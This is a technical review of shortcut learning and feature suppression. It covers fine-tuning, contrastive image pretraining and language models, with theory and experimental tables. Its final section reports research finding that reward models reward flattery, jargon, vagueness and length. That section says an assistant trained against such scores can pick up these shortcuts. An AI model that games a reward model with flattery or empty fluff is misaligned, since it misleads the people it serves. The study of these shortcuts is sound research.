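Fine-tuning and training from a random start give equal errors when the tasks are 60 degrees apart. When the tasks are at right angles and there are half as many examples as dimensions, fine-tuning gives an error of 1, compared with 0.5 from a random start. If the pretrained features are frozen, a random start becomes the better choice sooner. Again without noise, it has the lower error once γ exceeds cos²θ, which at 60 degrees means a quarter as many examples as dimensions.

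Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-layer networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero. The target depended on 100 hidden units, and the pretraining task left some of them out. With frozen features, the more units pretraining had missed, the fewer examples a randomly initialized network needed to outperform the pretrained one. Pretraining in a regime between lazy and full feature learning eliminated the disadvantage.

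This fits the theory in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025). The very wide linear networks analysed there strengthen the pretraining direction but keep their original general features, rather than collapsing onto a single direction. With unlimited pretraining data, the strengthened direction never hurts later learning, even when the features are frozen.

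When the pretraining and new task directions are 60 degrees apart, with half as many examples as dimensions and no noise, a random start has an error of 0.5, and frozen features that have collapsed to one direction have an error of 0.75. In Lauditi and colleagues' formula, the error is about 0.39 for features that keep all directions but emphasize the pretraining direction fivefold. Negative transfer returned when pretraining data were scarce, because strong feature learning then fitted chance patterns in the small sample. Letting the features change again on the new task often helped in that case.

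### Learning a missing feature from fewer examples

Two theoretical papers from 2026 show that fine-tuning can need much less data than training from a random start, even when pretraining has missed something the task requires. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) keeps the pretrained rule as the starting point, as the cow example does, instead of resetting the output to zero. In the limit the paper studies, training penalizes a new feature by the absolute value of its weight, but doesn't penalize a feature that pretraining already used if its weight keeps the same sign.

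Suppose a task depends on *k* of *d* possible features and pretraining found all but *m* of them, without including any irrelevant ones. If the signs are right and the labels have no noise, a number of examples on the order of

*k + m log d*

is enough to recover the target exactly. For 50 relevant features out of 10,000, two of them missing, this expression comes to about 68. Without help from pretraining, the usual estimate is on the order of *k* log(*d/k*), or about 265. The theory leaves out constant factors, so these figures only show how the two requirements compare.

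However, fine-tuning can also reuse, without penalty, irrelevant features that pretraining happened to use. Declèves and colleagues proved that with noisy labels, enough data and a suitable stopping time, fine-tuning can find all the relevant features and correct wrong signs before it adds any new irrelevant ones. But irrelevant features from pretraining may remain. In the cow example, the network could learn the outline and still give some weight to grass.

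Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved a similar advantage for a nonlinear network. The target is the sum of *m* + 1 ReLU units. The network starts with *m* of them exactly right, plus one tiny unit pointing in a random direction. Fine-tuning can learn the missing unit from a number of examples proportional to *d*, the number of input dimensions, however large *m* is. Any method that learns all the units from scratch needs at least on the order of *m* × *d* examples.

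The proof rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the inputs are Gaussian noise, that the units point in mutually perpendicular directions, and that *d* is at least on the order of *m*². It also assumes that training adjusts the last layer so much faster than the first that the last layer is always optimal for the current features. Finally, it assumes that pretraining has supplied correct features, so no shortcut could permanently take the missing unit's place.

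Even so, the missing unit learns slowly at first. The old units' last-layer weights partly make up for its absence, and its early updates are only about 1/*m* of their later size, so learning speeds up only after a time proportional to *m*. Pretraining here reduces the number of examples needed, but the pretrained features still delay the new one. Without the condition on *d*, the new unit might also start in a region from which training leads to a wrong solution.

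### When fine-tuning damages good features

Fine-tuning can go wrong even when pretraining has supplied everything the task needs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced the problem to the new last layer, which usually starts with random or zero weights. While that layer is still inaccurate, training to reduce its errors also changes the earlier layers.

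In another small example, the target is *x* + *y*, and a pretrained first layer already computes it as *px* + *qy* with *p* = *q* = 1. The last layer multiplies this by *v*, which starts at 0 and should become 1. But *y* is always 0 in the fine-tuning data. Training all the weights changes *v* and *p* together until their product is 1, with *p* at 1.27 and *v* at 0.79. Since *q* has no effect on the training error, it stays at 1. The network is now right on every training example, but for an input with *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

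The remedy is to train the last layer first, with the earlier layers frozen, and then fine-tune all the layers. In the illustration, *v* reaches 1 while *p* is frozen. The training error is then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the network is correct on all inputs.

For two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that at every point in training, ordinary fine-tuning has a positive error on inputs unlike the training data, so stopping early doesn't eliminate the error. They then compared the methods on ten tests using real images that differed from the training images. In one, the network trained on sketches and had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. The table gives average accuracies.

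| Method | Pictures like the training data | Different pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the last layer, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on all but two of the ten tests, the two whose pictures closely resembled the training data. The researchers also checked the explanation directly on one dataset of animal photographs. Full fine-tuning changed the features of pictures like the training data more than the features of pictures unlike it, and training the last layer before full fine-tuning made both changes about 20 times smaller.

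Full fine-tuning lost part of what pretraining had provided, but both it and last-layer training still did better than training from scratch, so this damage isn't negative transfer. The advantage of leaving features alone also depends on their quality. When the pretrained features were weaker, full fine-tuning could do better on different pictures.

Training the last layer first works less well when a feature is missing, according to Boursier and Flammarion. They fine-tuned a small network that had 20 correct units and needed one more, using 4,000 examples with 500 dimensions. The first stage gave the old units the wrong last-layer weights to compensate for the missing unit. The second stage had to correct those weights and changed the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. Test error was low at first and then rose.

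Adjusting the last layer much faster than the first throughout training kept the old features almost unchanged and gave a much lower test error, but it took many more passes through the data. Penalizing changes to the first layer's pretrained values also worked well, although it could hinder learning if a new task needed the old features to change slightly.

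## Image models whose pretraining leaves features out

Training the last layer first protects good features, but only if pretraining has supplied them. Many image models are pretrained without labels to tell pictures apart, and a few features may be enough for that. Feature suppression is the failure to learn one feature because another already satisfies the training objective. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), a study of leukaemia diagnosis, defines it as the representation losing information about at least one of a chosen set of target features, since no encoder keeps every detail of a picture.

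### How contrastive pretraining works

SimCLR, a widely used pretraining method, takes a batch of photographs and makes two altered copies of each, called views, by cropping at random and shifting the colours. A network called the encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, scaled to give a point on a sphere of radius 1. Training adjusts the encoder's weights to move views of the same photograph closer together and views of different photographs farther apart.

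The error that training reduces is the InfoNCE loss. For one view it is

*−log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ) ) ]*

*s⁺* is the view's similarity to its partner, the other view of the same photograph, and each *sᵢ* is its similarity to a view of a different photograph. Similarities run from −1 to 1. The fraction works like the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch. Reducing the loss raises this fraction by pulling partners together and pushing away views of other photographs, which add more to the denominator the closer they are. The temperature τ sets how much the nearest ones count, and at a low temperature they account for almost the whole sum.

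### A perfect score without shape

Chen, Luo and Li (2021) used datasets with competing features to study feature suppression in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. According to *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), they showed that a few bits of an easy feature shared by both views can completely prevent a model from learning other features.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that an encoder can minimise the contrastive loss while leaving features out. Suppose every picture has a colour and a shape, which vary independently. When each picture is compared with a very large number of others, the loss splits into two parts. One is lowest when two views of the same picture have the same representation, and the other is lowest when the representations of all pictures spread evenly over the sphere on which they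 lie. An encoder that outputs only colour, or only shape, can minimise both parts. If it has done so with colour alone, learning shape in further training cannot lower its loss.

The proof assumes that each feature varies enough to fill the sphere by itself. With only ten colours, an encoder that used colour alone would confuse many pictures, and how much this matters depends on the temperature. In a batch of 512 pictures, each view is pushed away from 1,022 views of other pictures, about 102 of which share its colour. If the encoder gives those 102 a similarity of 1 and the rest 0, they make up about 45% of the sum at a temperature of 0.5 and over 99.9% at 0.1. Each view's share of the sum is also its share of the push, so at the lower temperature nearly all the push is towards separating pictures that colour cannot distinguish.

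Robinson and colleagues tested this on Trifeature, a set of 100,000 artificial images, each with one of ten colours, ten textures and ten shapes (a white striped trapezoid, for example). They left out the alterations that change colour, and used linear probes to test which features the encoders had learned. At high temperatures, the probes recovered colour well but texture and shape poorly. Lowering the temperature improved the results for texture and shape but worsened those for colour. Choosing more of the comparison pictures from those the encoder represented similarly had the same effect.

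A second theorem explains this trade-off. If all the pictures in a comparison share a feature, an encoder with the lowest loss must suppress it. Training that focuses on comparisons between pictures of the same colour therefore helps the encoder learn shape and texture but makes it less likely to represent colour.

Among 33 encoders, those with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. However, the researchers computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, regardless of the encoder's training temperature, so this correlation may partly reflect differences in training temperature.

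They also laid copies of a handwritten digit over photographs of objects. When the pretraining task was too easy, a probe identified the object less accurately from the pretrained encoder than from the same network with its random starting weights.

The size of the trade-off varies. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, repeated the Trifeature test, where guessing would be right 10% of the time:

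| Temperature | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 91% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 99% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 44% |

Colour did not suffer at any of these temperatures, and shape did best at the middle one.

### Weakening the features in use

Robinson and colleagues proposed a remedy called implicit feature modification. For each view, it shifts the partner's representation away from the view's own and the representations of all other pictures towards it. In the loss, this replaces *s⁺* with *s⁺* − ε and each *sᵢ* with *sᵢ* + ε, where ε is the size of the shift. The shift weakens the features that currently distinguish the pair from other pictures, so the model has to use new ones to reduce the loss further. Training averages this loss with the ordinary one, which helps preserve the features already learned.

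On Trifeature, the method improved the probes' accuracy for all three features at each of three temperatures. The gains on real images were smaller. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On lung scans, the method raised the share of variation in lung function that the predictions explained from 0.566 to as much as 0.615, but it hardly changed predictions of emphysema and breathlessness grades.

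### What SimCLR, MoCo and CLIP miss

Zhang and colleagues measured suppression in SimCLR and in MoCo-v2, a related method that compares each view with a stored queue of earlier ones. Besides Trifeature, they used images that combined a small photograph and an unrelated handwritten digit as separate layers. The table gives linear probe accuracy.

| Feature | SimCLR | MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature: colour | 100% | 100% |
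| Trifeature: texture | 92% | 99% |
| Trifeature: shape | 44% | 85% |
| Stacked pictures: digit | 99% | 98% |
| Stacked pictures: object | 10% | 77% |

The probe on SimCLR did no better than guessing among the ten kinds of object. Choosing the best of three temperatures raised its accuracy to 29%. Implicit feature modification lowered it to 11%, although the same method raised accuracy on shape in Trifeature from 81% to 99%.

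CLIP applies the same loss to pictures and captions, pulling each picture towards its own caption and pushing it away from the captions of other pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested CLIP on MMVP, a benchmark of picture pairs that CLIP represents very similarly although they differ in one of nine attributes. The model has to match the pictures to statements such as "a rabbit facing left" and "a rabbit facing right". CLIP averaged 20%, with 40% for colour and appearance, 27% for orientation, 13% for written text, and only 7% for counting and for relative position.

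The benchmark consists of pairs that CLIP confuses, so these scores don't measure how often CLIP fails on ordinary pictures. The scores are also coarse, because each attribute probably has only 15 test items (every score is a multiple of one-fifteenth).

*Learning the Unlearned* proposes a remedy that trains in stages. After ordinary pretraining, the method clusters the pictures by their representations. It then trains a new encoder with comparison pictures from the same cluster only, so the features that define the cluster no longer help tell pictures apart. After several rounds, it joins the representations from all the encoders, which preserves the earlier features. On the stacked pictures, accuracy reached 87% for objects and 99% for digits, though three encoders took three times as much training as one.

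The researchers retrained only the last six blocks of CLIP's image encoder in each of three stages, using a large set of captioned pictures. CLIP's average score on MMVP rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. Its score on colour and appearance rose from 40% to 80%, but its score on orientation fell from 27% to 7%. The researchers did not compare this method with ordinary further training on the same pictures, so the new data may explain some of the gain.

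### When destroying a feature helps

The alterations used in contrastive pretraining also affect what an encoder learns. If the two views of a picture differ in colour, for instance, colour is less useful for matching them, so the usual advice is to choose alterations that preserve whatever the later task needs. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) gives the example of alterations that stretch the images, which may keep a model from learning to detect small but important changes in shape.

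Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) found in *Feature Dropout* that this advice can fail when one model has to serve several tasks. They laid shapes, digits or letters over photographs and pretrained encoders with SimCLR. They used the standard alterations for some encoders, while for others a second network learned to alter the pictures, within a limit, to make matching as hard as possible. This network often obscured the added symbol, for example by drawing extra strokes on a digit. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the learned alterations and the second for the standard ones.

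| Pictures | Accuracy on objects | Accuracy on added symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 84.5% / 86.2% | – |
| With shapes | 79.8% / 76.0% | 100% / 100% |
| With digits | 69.3% / 58.8% | 94.3% / 86.7% |
| With letters | 71.9% / 74.8% | 96.9% / 94.1% |

When digits were laid over the photographs, the learned alterations improved accuracy on both tasks, even though they often made the digit unreadable. The digit was visible in enough views for the encoder to learn it, but in too few for the encoder to rely on it alone. When the photographs had nothing laid over them, the standard alterations did slightly better. The learned alterations also improved accuracy on both tasks for recordings of spoken digits over background noise. Accuracy on the spoken digit was 61%, compared with 54% and 10% for two standard sets of alterations, and accuracy on the type of noise was 97%, compared with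 43% and 47%.

Tamkin and colleagues also proved that, in a linear contrastive model, adding noise to one partly learned feature makes the next training step improve the other features more, if those features are still poorly learned and the weights are small. Improving some features may make others worse, though. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, feature dropout raised accuracy on the stacked objects from 29% to 78%, but lowered it from 98% to 86% on the digits and from 100% to 78% on the colours in Trifeature.

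### Pretraining on everything

*Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* attributes suppression in audio models to the content of the training corpus. Broadening the pretraining mixture to include every task may not be enough to prevent missing features. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025) argue that a network pretrained with labels can miss features a task needs even when the mixture contains that task and pretraining data is unlimited.

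They illustrate it with two features and four kinds of example. Positive examples have feature values of (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and negative examples have (0, 1) or (0, −1). Each of four tasks leaves out one kind. If a positive kind is missing, the first feature alone separates the classes, and if a negative kind is missing, the second does. In the mixture, no straight line separates the positive examples from the negative ones, so the best linear classifier misclassifies the rarest kind and needs only one feature for the other three.

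If pretraining keeps only the first feature, a new last layer can solve two of the tasks perfectly, but it gets at least 25% of the examples wrong on each of the other two. A network trained directly on any one task makes no errors. These errors depend on the last layer being linear. The first feature is 0 for every negative example and 1 or −1 for every positive one, so a layer that could compute its absolute value would solve all four tasks.

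According to Yang and colleagues, real networks lose features because training favours sparse solutions. Large training steps, penalties on large weights and early stopping tend to make a network keep the features that reduce the error quickly and discard others that carry similar information. Which features it keeps depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. They say that a network would learn every feature if it fitted the whole mixture without error, but that this seldom happens with large mixtures.

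If chance decides which features a network keeps, several networks together should have more features than one. The researchers trained between one and five networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, keeping total training roughly equal. They then joined the networks' representations and trained a linear classifier on them for each of several datasets, including iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories).

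| Networks and training steps | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 × 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 × 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 × 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

Five briefly trained networks did much better than one fully trained network on the new datasets, but slightly worse on ImageNet. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gain. In an earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, four joined networks reached 46.6% on iNaturalist, while a single network with as many weights reached 37.3%. Shorter training might explain some of the gain, because the comparison did not include a single network stopped at 80,000 steps.

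These results support the idea that separate training runs learn different features, but they don't test the paper's main claim about mixtures, because ImageNet was the only pretraining data and the gains were on other datasets. For tasks inside a mixture, the paper relies on the four-point example and on earlier studies, such as one in which small networks trained directly on genetic tasks outperformed large pretrained models. Those networks also differed from the pretrained models in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

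### Absent or unused

A new last layer can use a feature that the original layer ignored, but it cannot distinguish a rabbit facing left from one facing right if the frozen encoder gives them identical representations.

In practice, a feature is often only partly missing. Yang and colleagues cite experiments that first trained networks on pictures in which a misleading feature matched the label 99% of the time. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 94% on clothing and 81% on photographs of objects, compared with 97% and 90% for networks trained directly on balanced data. The first networks had therefore learned most of what the task needed, but a linear layer could not recover the rest.

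The missing information may still exist earlier in the network. In the CLIP experiment, the early blocks stayed frozen, so anything the later blocks learned about colour or condition must have come from what the early blocks passed on. Retraining several layers can recover such a feature when training a new last layer cannot.

Full fine-tuning can change the early layers too. Yang and colleagues argue that it has the same limits as training only a last layer, but they assume that the weights stay close to their pretrained values, as in the lazy regime. Outside that regime, fine-tuning can build a missing feature, as Boursier and Flammarion proved for a small network under strong assumptions. As in the cow example, this requires new data for which the existing features lead to wrong predictions.

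It is less clear how well full fine-tuning recovers suppressed features in large image models. The contrastive experiments used linear probes or retrained only part of the encoder. None compared fully fine-tuning an encoder that had suppressed a feature with training one from scratch on the same labelled images. The experiments show that a frozen encoder can limit the final result, but not whether full fine-tuning would remove that limit or how long it would take.

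## Language models choosing between a surface cue and a grammatical rule

Most of the experiments on image models kept the pretrained encoder frozen, so the failures could be due to a feature the encoder lacked. Researchers working on language models usually fine-tune all the weights, and some first check that the model can learn the intended feature when no shortcut competes with it. If a model passes this check but still relies on the shortcut when both are available, a missing feature is not the reason.

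Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built a test of this kind from short English sentences that a model must sort into two classes. They used four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or whether the sentence contains an adjective. They also used five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or has capital letters like a title. Pairing each grammatical feature with each surface feature gave 20 tasks. These sentences come from one of them:

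| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

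Every sentence has a verb in "-ing", so to apply the grammatical rule the model has to work out whether that verb is the main one. The rule and the presence of "the" give the same labels in training but opposite labels in the test. The test sentences also follow new templates, so memorising the training patterns doesn't help.

The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers on the test sentences and the labels that the grammatical rule gives:

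*(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]*

TP and TN count the correct "yes" and "no" answers, and FP and FN count the wrong ones. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface cue. If half the labels and half the answers are "yes", the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so a model that follows the rule on 90% of the sentences scores 0.8.

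### Learning a feature long before relying on it

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa-style models, which learn by filling in hidden words. They trained three on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words, and also included the public RoBERTa model, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. Before the main test, they fine-tuned each model on tasks with only one useful feature. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly, but those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two grammatical features poorly, and the researchers left those cases out.

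They then replaced a small share of the 10,000 training sentences with separating examples, in which the grammatical rule gives the right label and the surface cue gives the wrong one.

| Words of pretraining | Rule followed without separating examples | Share of separating examples at which grammar takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Mostly the surface cue | Incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | Mostly the surface cue | Between 0.3% and 1% |
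| 100 million | Mostly the surface cue | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Mostly the surface cue | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Often grammar, but still often the surface cue | Partly there at 0% |

A model could learn some grammatical features in isolation from a million words of pretraining, but it tended to rely on grammar over a surface cue only after somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

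A few separating examples could make up for a lot of pretraining. When the task paired irregular past-tense verbs with title-style capitals, the public RoBERTa needed 10 separating sentences among the 10,000 to follow the grammatical rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The models pretrained on 1 million words never adopted the rule, although they eventually stopped relying on the capitals.

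The models' choice also depended on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without examples that separated it from the grammatical rule, but they relied heavily on title-style capitals. When the cue was the word "the", only the public RoBERTa usually followed the grammatical rule without such examples.

The step from 1 billion to 30 billion words also changed the kind of text. The 12 new models learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, while the public model had also seen news and web pages. Warstadt and colleagues didn't fine-tune a network from random weights, so we can't tell from their results whether a little pretraining was worse than none. The results do show that a model can learn the wrong rule even when it is able to learn the right one, and that more pretraining made this less common.

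### Extractability and separating evidence

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict which rule a model would learn. They started from a known failure of BERT, another model that learns by filling in hidden words. After fine-tuning to decide whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two share all their words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against the shortcut, since the first sentence did not imply the second in 10% of the pairs with this kind of overlap.

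According to Lovering and colleagues, the outcome depends on two quantities. The separating evidence is

*(training examples with the shortcut feature but not the intended one) / (all training examples)*

Extractability is how easily a feature can be read out of a model's representation. The researchers measured it by counting bits, as in the compression account of simplicity bias. A feature's description length is the total cost of sending its labels in blocks, where each block costs more bits the worse a classifier trained on the earlier blocks predicts it. The relative extractability of the intended feature is

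*(description length of the shortcut) / (description length of the intended feature)*

Suppose a model must learn whether a verb agrees with its subject, but the grammatical sentences in its training data also begin with "often". Here are invented costs for sending 1,000 labels for each feature:

| Labels | "Often", bits per label | Agreement, bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
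| Next 300 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Last 500 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| Total bits | 114 | 390 |

The relative extractability of agreement is 114/390, or 0.29, so "often" is much easier to extract. If 20 of 2,000 fine-tuning sentences begin with "often" but are ungrammatical, the separating evidence is 1%, and a model that uses only "often" gets 99% of the training sentences right. More pretraining might reduce the total for agreement from 390 to 110 bits, which would raise the ratio to 1.04. Under this account, the model should then need fewer separating examples, but there is no formula for how many.

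Extractability plays the role of what Hermann and colleagues call availability, and separating examples lower the shortcut's predictivity.

Lovering and colleagues first tested the account on a small network trained from random weights to classify sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect, the network made no errors when 0.1% of the examples were separating examples. When the intended feature was that the first and last numbers were equal, its relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept making errors even with a large share of separating examples.

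They then fine-tuned pretrained language models on 20 pairs of features in grammar tasks. For each pair, they compared relative extractability with the smallest share of separating examples a model needed to get nearly perfect results. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models generally needed less evidence when the intended feature was easier to extract. In some pairs, the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, and the models learned it without any separating examples.

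These correlations don't prove that extractability causes the choice, because the researchers compared different features instead of changing only how easy one feature was to extract. They also let all the model's weights change when measuring extractability, so a short description length means that a feature is quick to learn from the pretrained weights, but it may not be readable from the frozen representation.

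A model can also rely on the stronger feature in a larger-scale version of the cow problem. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose when all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English. The model classified English code and Spanish prose by language.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* that extractability does not carry over easily to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. They found that models still favoured some features over others when the examples were ambiguous, and that simple explanations in the prompt could change which feature the models used.

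### Learning from rewards

Language models also learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, receives a numerical reward for it, and becomes more likely to produce text that earns high rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested Lovering and colleagues' account in this setting.

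GPT-2 had to continue the openings of film reviews. It earned a high reward for positive text if the opening had the intended feature, and for negative text if it did not. In one task, the intended feature was a good rating, such as 8/10, and the shortcut was the word "review" after the rating. The last column of the table gives the share of separating examples that GPT-2 needed before it earned high rewards on openings with only the shortcut.

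| Intended feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Separating examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| Good rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, after the shortcut if both appear | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, before the shortcut if both appear | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
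| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order fits the account, and Cruz and colleagues found a statistically significant correlation between relative extractability and reward when there were no separating examples. But at the 50% in the first row, GPT-2 seems to have learned to write negative text every time rather than to count spaces. With that many separating examples, three-quarters of the training openings called for negative text, and GPT-2's reward fell sharply on openings with both features.

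Results were also mixed on openings that had the intended feature without the shortcut, a combination that never appeared in training. Adding training examples that separated the two features helped in the rating task but not reliably in the others. The model may have learned a separate response for each combination it had seen, without learning which feature mattered.

The researchers got similar results with a larger GPT-2 and with rewards based on toxicity. But they discarded runs in which the model failed to earn high rewards on openings with neither feature. They also tested only one shortcut at a time, whereas ordinary training data may contain many.

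### How pretraining can weaken a shortcut

If extractability affects which rule a model learns, pretraining should help whenever it makes the intended feature easier to extract. *Think Twice* (2023) found this pattern in models that answer questions about a passage. Models with more pretraining data and more weights generally relied less on misleading cues. But better accuracy on new datasets did not always mean less reliance on these cues, because some of them worked on the new datasets too.

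Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, offers a mathematical reason why filling in hidden words might help. Suppose the training data for a hate-speech detector contain words for minority groups mostly in hateful posts. The words are a shortcut, while the rest of each post, its context, determines whether it is hateful. To fill in a hidden word, a pretrained model has to estimate

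*Π = P(word | context)*

Chiang proved that if this estimate is exact, Π carries at least as much information about the label as the word does. The context determines the label, and Π contains everything the context reveals about the word, so the word adds no information about the label once Π is known. Chiang also proved that a simple linear classifier can learn from Π at least as fast as from the word. Pretraining thus supplies a feature that comes from the context and is as easy to use as the shortcut.

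In a small artificial task, a shortcut that was right 96% of the time delayed learning, as grass did in the linear network. A two-layer network with a random start took an average of 1,953 training steps to reach perfect accuracy. A network first pretrained to predict the shortcut from the context took 857. When the shortcut carried no information, the two networks took 392 and 407 steps, respectively.

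Chiang also trained hate-speech detectors on posts in which every hateful example mentioned a minority group, and measured how often the detectors flagged harmless posts that mentioned one.

| Pretraining | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Filling in hidden words, never the group names | 32.5% |
| Filling in the same number of hidden words, chosen at random | 25.7% |

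Hiding the group names accounts for about 7 points of the improvement, as the theory predicts. The other 14 or so must come from something else that pretraining provides. The proof is also incomplete, because the model estimates every word in the sentence, and its estimates for other words may depend on the shortcut. The argument is about models that see the context on both sides of a hidden word, whereas most current assistants are built on models that predict the next word from the preceding text.

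### Answering questions about a video without watching it

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are far smaller than today's models. In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) studied seven newer models that take both video and text. They fine-tuned the models on multiple-choice questions about short clips, such as whether someone is covering or uncovering an object. To test for a shortcut, they gave the models the question and the possible answers without the video.

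Before training, the researchers discarded every question that the base model answered correctly from the text alone in three attempts with the options shuffled. Fine-tuning still raised text-only accuracy by at least 20 percentage points in all seven models. The rise appeared in the first pass through the data and with as few as 1,000 questions. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new questions like those in training and on Perception Test, which has different videos and differently worded questions. The last column shows their remedy, VETO.

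| Test | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with VETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, with video | 49.1% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| Similar questions, text only | 19.3% | 49.8% | 25.3% |
| Perception Test, with video | 61.1% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| Perception Test, text only | 21.3% | 38.3% | 26.2% |

On similar questions, the shortcut is hard to notice because accuracy with the video also rises by 40 points. On Perception Test, ordinary fine-tuning made the model better at guessing from the text but no better with the video. The harm was smaller on four of five further benchmarks, where ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy with the video, in one case from 41.3% to 53.1%.

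VETO first runs text-only questions through the base model and records which directions the model's internal activations mainly occupy. After each fine-tuning step, VETO removes the part of the weight change that would alter the model's response along those directions. Nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. Blocking the same number of random directions had no effect, and neither did reshuffling the answer options during training. VETO also beat ordinary fine-tuning on all five additional benchmarks. But it can block valid new uses of the text along with the shortcut, and the researchers tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

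The filtering makes it unlikely that the models simply kept guessing from text as before. They seem to have learned new regularities in how the answer options were worded during fine-tuning. Pretraining on large amounts of text may have made those regularities easy to learn, but Shin and colleagues had no model without that pretraining for comparison.

### Shortcuts in the models that give rewards

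When developers train an assistant on human preferences, they often use a reward model, a language model fine-tuned to score responses. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores so that

*P(first response is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))*

matches their choices, where *r₁* and *r₂* are the scores. The assistant then learns to produce responses with high scores, so it can pick up any shortcut in the reward model.

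In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether reward models rely on five possible shortcuts: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses so that one feature became much stronger and the rest stayed as similar as possible, then asked people which version was better. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the jargon and vagueness pairs. They disagreed on only about 15% of the list formatting pairs, because people liked lists too.

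The training data gave only weak support for some of these shortcuts. When only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. This fits the view that models can rely too heavily on features that are easy to extract, although Bharadwaj and colleagues did not measure how easy these features were to extract.

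Separating examples also helped here. When the researchers added training pairs that labelled the response with the exaggerated feature as worse, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and results on a general benchmark changed little.

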